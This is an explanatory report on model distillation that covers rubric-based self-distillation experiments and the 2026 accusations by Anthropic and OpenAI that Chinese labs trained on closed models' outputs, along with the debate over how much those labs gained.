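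A teacher's output could serve as the feedback, but seeing the answer can distort the learner's scores. With "83 × 97" in its prompt, the learner might penalise dividing 8,051 by 3, 7 and 11, which are sensible steps when the factors are unknown, and favour trying 83 at once. The damage that Lee, Lee and colleagues found when a model wrote reasoning towards a known answer could therefore recur through misleading scores for each token. Penaloza and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem, with words such as "hint" causing very large divergences. They penalised these words, but the penalty made little difference to the final results.

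Rezaei and colleagues apply the same idea to rubrics. A frozen copy of the starting model has the rubric in its prompt, and the learner writes one response without it. Training moves the learner's probabilities at each token towards the copy's, so training doesn't need a judge. The copy performs much better with the rubric. On medical questions, Qwen-2.5-7B met 78% of the weighted criteria with the rubric and 33% without it.

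The learner kept only a small part of this improvement after training. Across four models, it gained an average of 6.1 points on medical questions and 4.9 on science questions, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Rezaei and colleagues consider the two methods equally good, and a stronger judge sometimes put GRPO ahead. The main advantage over GRPO is lower cost, since GRPO needed about a million calls to the judge for the medical questions alone.

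Rezaei and colleagues left the reasoning out of the loss for models that reason before answering. The copy's reasoning sometimes referred to the rubric, which the learner couldn't see, and including reasoning tokens in the loss lowered scores by 2 to 4 points. The learner therefore got a token-by-token signal only on the final response and no direct guidance on how to reason.

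## How much laboratories gain from another model's outputs in practice

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused several Chinese companies of training on their closed models' text on a far larger scale than in the published experiments. The accusations cover imitating answers, training on hidden reasoning, and using a closed model to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the accused companies' models improved as a result. US officials treat the gain as central to those companies' progress, while some researchers who train models think it is modest.

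### What the companies allege

Anthropic made the first detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and added more in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Both reports use "distillation" to mean training on a stronger model's outputs, and both count exchanges with Claude. An exchange is roughly one request and its response.

| Company | Period | Alleged exchanges | Alleged use |
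|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February | over 150,000 | reasoning text, grading with rubrics, uncontroversial answers to political questions |
| Moonshot | reported in February | over 3.4 million | tool use, programming, data analysis, later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | reported in February | over 13 million | programming and tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | data for SFT and reinforcement learning, judging some answers |
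| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | reasoning text for SFT |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | reasoning text, replies to its own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | collecting and cleaning reasoning text, judging outputs |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | reasoning text, replies to its own customers |

Anthropic says it is highly confident about which company was behind each campaign. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. That count overlaps with the later one.

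The February report alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to write reasoning that could have led to an already finished response. This is trace reconstruction with the teacher as the reconstruction model. By September, most of the alleged campaigns were trying to obtain the hidden reasoning itself.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to distill its models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. On 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 requests aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, from more than 4,000 users. The attempts did not necessarily succeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but is unsure whether a single actor was behind all of it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort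 to copy its AI model capabilities*.

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its model Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The Chinese government had already called such accusations groundless, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Xinmei Shen, 2026) cites researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. The September reports that followed gave more detail, but outsiders can check little of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

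One piece of evidence doesn't depend on the accusers. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. K3 had probably trained on some of Claude's text, though such text also circulates on the public internet. Even if Moonshot collected the text deliberately, K3's use of Claude's name doesn't show how much ability K3 gained from it.

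US officials have made the strongest claims about the effect. In September, three security agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it, according to CyberScoop. In a more restrained memo in April, the White House said the resulting models appear to match American ones (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) but lack their full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

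### The value of a strong grader

Grading fits reinforcement learning best of the alleged uses, because the learner writes the attempts and the closed model only scores them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS that argues for a large effect, explains that almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether an attempt has translated a whole codebase into another programming language and preserved every connected feature.

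A model's explanation of a grade can be more useful to a developer than the grade itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share information about these campaigns, describes this in *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026). If a developer asks a strong closed model to explain its grading, the explanation contains the model's criteria for quality, how it identifies errors and how much weight it gives each factor. Another model can learn from that reasoning. The developer could also train its own grader on the explanations and then score millions of attempts without the closed model. If the model being trained wrote the graded attempts, the explanations address its own mistakes, much as the expert's corrections do in DAgger.

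In the February report, only DeepSeek's alleged grading was explicitly for reinforcement learning. Zhipu allegedly had Claude judge outputs and filter training data. That takes one grade per example, whereas reinforcement learning needs a grade for every new attempt. Anthropic says a reinforcement learning run needs tens of thousands of different tasks. With 50,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each, one pass requires 800,000 grades. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have covered less than a fifth of that pass, even if all had been for grading. They might have been enough to train a grader, since Ye and colleagues trained their discriminator with 200,000 prompts.

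Cost is another obstacle. For that single pass, a grader would read 8 billion tokens if each of the 800,000 attempts were 10,000 tokens long, and 8 trillion if each were 10 million. A closed grader is therefore most expensive on very long tasks, where a weaker grader is least likely to be good enough.

### The case for a modest effect

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, responded to Anthropic's February report in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. He expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect and thought its access was too scattered for a live reinforcement learning run. He thought the other two companies had enough text to improve their models meaningfully, and that such text could help a great deal with a skill for which a company had no training pipeline of its own.

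Lambert doubted that another model's outputs were crucial. Researchers have often found that a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make the student worse, so learning to use them is a research problem in itself. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning at scale. Most of the computation for that goes into generating attempts, which can't come from another model. Lambert saw closed models partly as a substitute for scarce chips, because a company that can't buy enough hardware to generate synthetic data can pay for someone else's model to do it.

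In August, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert wrote that distillation is mainly used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and mid-training, a stage in which the developer continues next-token training on selected text. This text seeds reasoning behaviour, and he thinks it would be very hard to train on without the reasoning itself. Distillation probably helps most when a model enters a new field, such as the physics problems of the CritPt benchmark, where American companies are far ahead. The developer must still generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less because reinforcement learning now contributes more of the final performance. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Open projects have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model has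 often worked best.

Lambert considers graders in reinforcement learning messy, and thinks a model as expensive as Anthropic's Fable 5 would be unaffordable as a grader and wouldn't add much. He suggests that the grading requests in Anthropic's report were used to initialise an internal model or run a small experiment. He wrote this before the September report, which alleges about 80 times as many exchanges by DeepSeek. The increase weakens his argument from small numbers for SFT, but it doesn't affect his view of graders, because Anthropic links the new exchanges to reasoning text and customer replies.

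Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have been used in training Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July, citing information held by the government, that Moonshot had used Fable 5. Anthropic's September report gives Lambert some support. It says the campaigns targeted the older Opus models, and it mentions only Zhipu as trying Fable, without success.

Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' text, argued in June that people have oversold the benefits of doing so. He calls such text a fantastic and fairly efficient start for a reasoning model, but he thinks the large improvements come from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In that stage, a developer trains the model on its own attempts, and another model's text would be harmfully off-policy. Losing access to American models would therefore do this stage little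 harm.

Reinforcement learning needs some initial successes, but Millidge says a developer can get them without a teacher by sampling many attempts, keeping the best and running SFT on those, although this takes more computation. Millidge points out that DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 from a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone. That version was less efficient and behaved slightly oddly, but it learned to reason. He adds that Western companies pay human experts to write out their reasoning, and that Chinese companies could do the same but use models because models are much cheaper.

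The controlled experiments support Millidge's argument for models that are already strong. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, SFT on a teacher's text before reinforcement learning added little for Qwen models and much more for the weaker Llama and Gemma models. But average scores can hide a larger benefit on problems that a model almost never solves, where sampling until an attempt succeeds could take an impractical amount of compute.

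Millidge says the real bottlenecks are elsewhere, for example in building varied training environments that a model can't cheat. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to develop such environments and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. Millidge doesn't count this kind of help, which could speed up reinforcement learning even if the learner never imitated the closed model's text.

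### What the volume shows

Lambert's February estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies the same assumption to other exchange counts and compares them with two SFT datasets. The DeepSeek-R1 figure is an estimate that CNAS cites from the research group Epoch AI.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| SFT dataset of DeepSeek-R1 | 6.4 billion |
| SFT dataset of Olmo 3 | 20 billion |
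| DeepSeek's alleged exchanges, February report | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's, February report | 150–400 billion |
| Alibaba's, May to July | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Requests OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July | 0.16–0.4 billion |

CNAS argues that the February total, even divided among the three companies, exceeds R1's dataset by orders of magnitude. But by these figures, a third of the total is about 8 to 21 times as large, and DeepSeek's own share is smaller than R1's dataset. Alibaba's alleged exchanges would amount to at least 75 times the Olmo 3 dataset. That is far more than SFT normally uses, though mid-training could use more data than SFT.

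However, the number of exchanges probably overstates the amount of training text. A programming agent sends a new request after each command, so a single task can produce dozens of exchanges that repeat the same history. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. If Alibaba kept an average of 1,000 useful tokens per exchange, its total would be 151 billion tokens rather than trillions.

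Even an exact count of training tokens wouldn't show how much a laboratory gained. Thinking Machines' scores rose more slowly as it added teacher responses, so most of a very large dataset may add little. Some teachers' outputs also harm the student model, as Qwen3-14B's did in Javaheri and colleagues' tests. An open model with visible reasoning might also provide much of what a company learns from Claude.

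CNAS infers that companies gain a lot from other models' outputs, because firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to invest so much in something that didn't pay off. That investment is good evidence that the outputs were worth their price. But if Lambert and Millidge are right that closed models are a cheap substitute for chips and human experts, companies would use them heavily even if the alternatives gave nearly the same result at a higher cost.

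### What would settle the size of the effect

According to CNAS, measuring the gain directly would require training a Chinese company's baseline model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts can't get the model, the distilled data or the company's other data, and CNAS estimates that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It suggests gathering less direct evidence from what Chinese developers say about distillation, from the intermediaries between them and American models, and from controlled experiments, though the experiments may not generalise to the largest training runs.

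A controlled experiment with an open base model could still answer much of the question. The comparison runs should replace the closed model's text instead of just removing it, because a company without Claude would use something else. One run could train on a closed model's outputs, another on an open teacher's reasoning on the same prompts, and a third on the learner's own best attempts. All three would then get the same long course of reinforcement learning. If the first run's lead disappeared, Millidge's account would be right for models of that size. If the lead persisted on problems the base model never solved, the closed model would have supplied something the learner couldn't easily find through reinforcement learning. A separate test could keep the learner and tasks fixed and compare a closed grader with an open one at equal cost.

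Anthropic and OpenAI could also disclose more. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It could publish the student's size, the number of exchanges, and the scores before training, after SFT and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's finding that exact traces helped more than summaries would be more informative if the company reported the scores and the amount of reinforcement learning. Both companies could separate the campaigns' training text from grading and customer replies, and report output tokens and distinct prompts for each.

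The accused companies hold the most direct evidence. They could publish how much of their SFT and mid-training text came from each outside model, along with scores at every stage of training. Researchers can use Kimi K3's weights to test how closely its text resembles Claude's, but not to find out how good K3 would have been without Claude's text.
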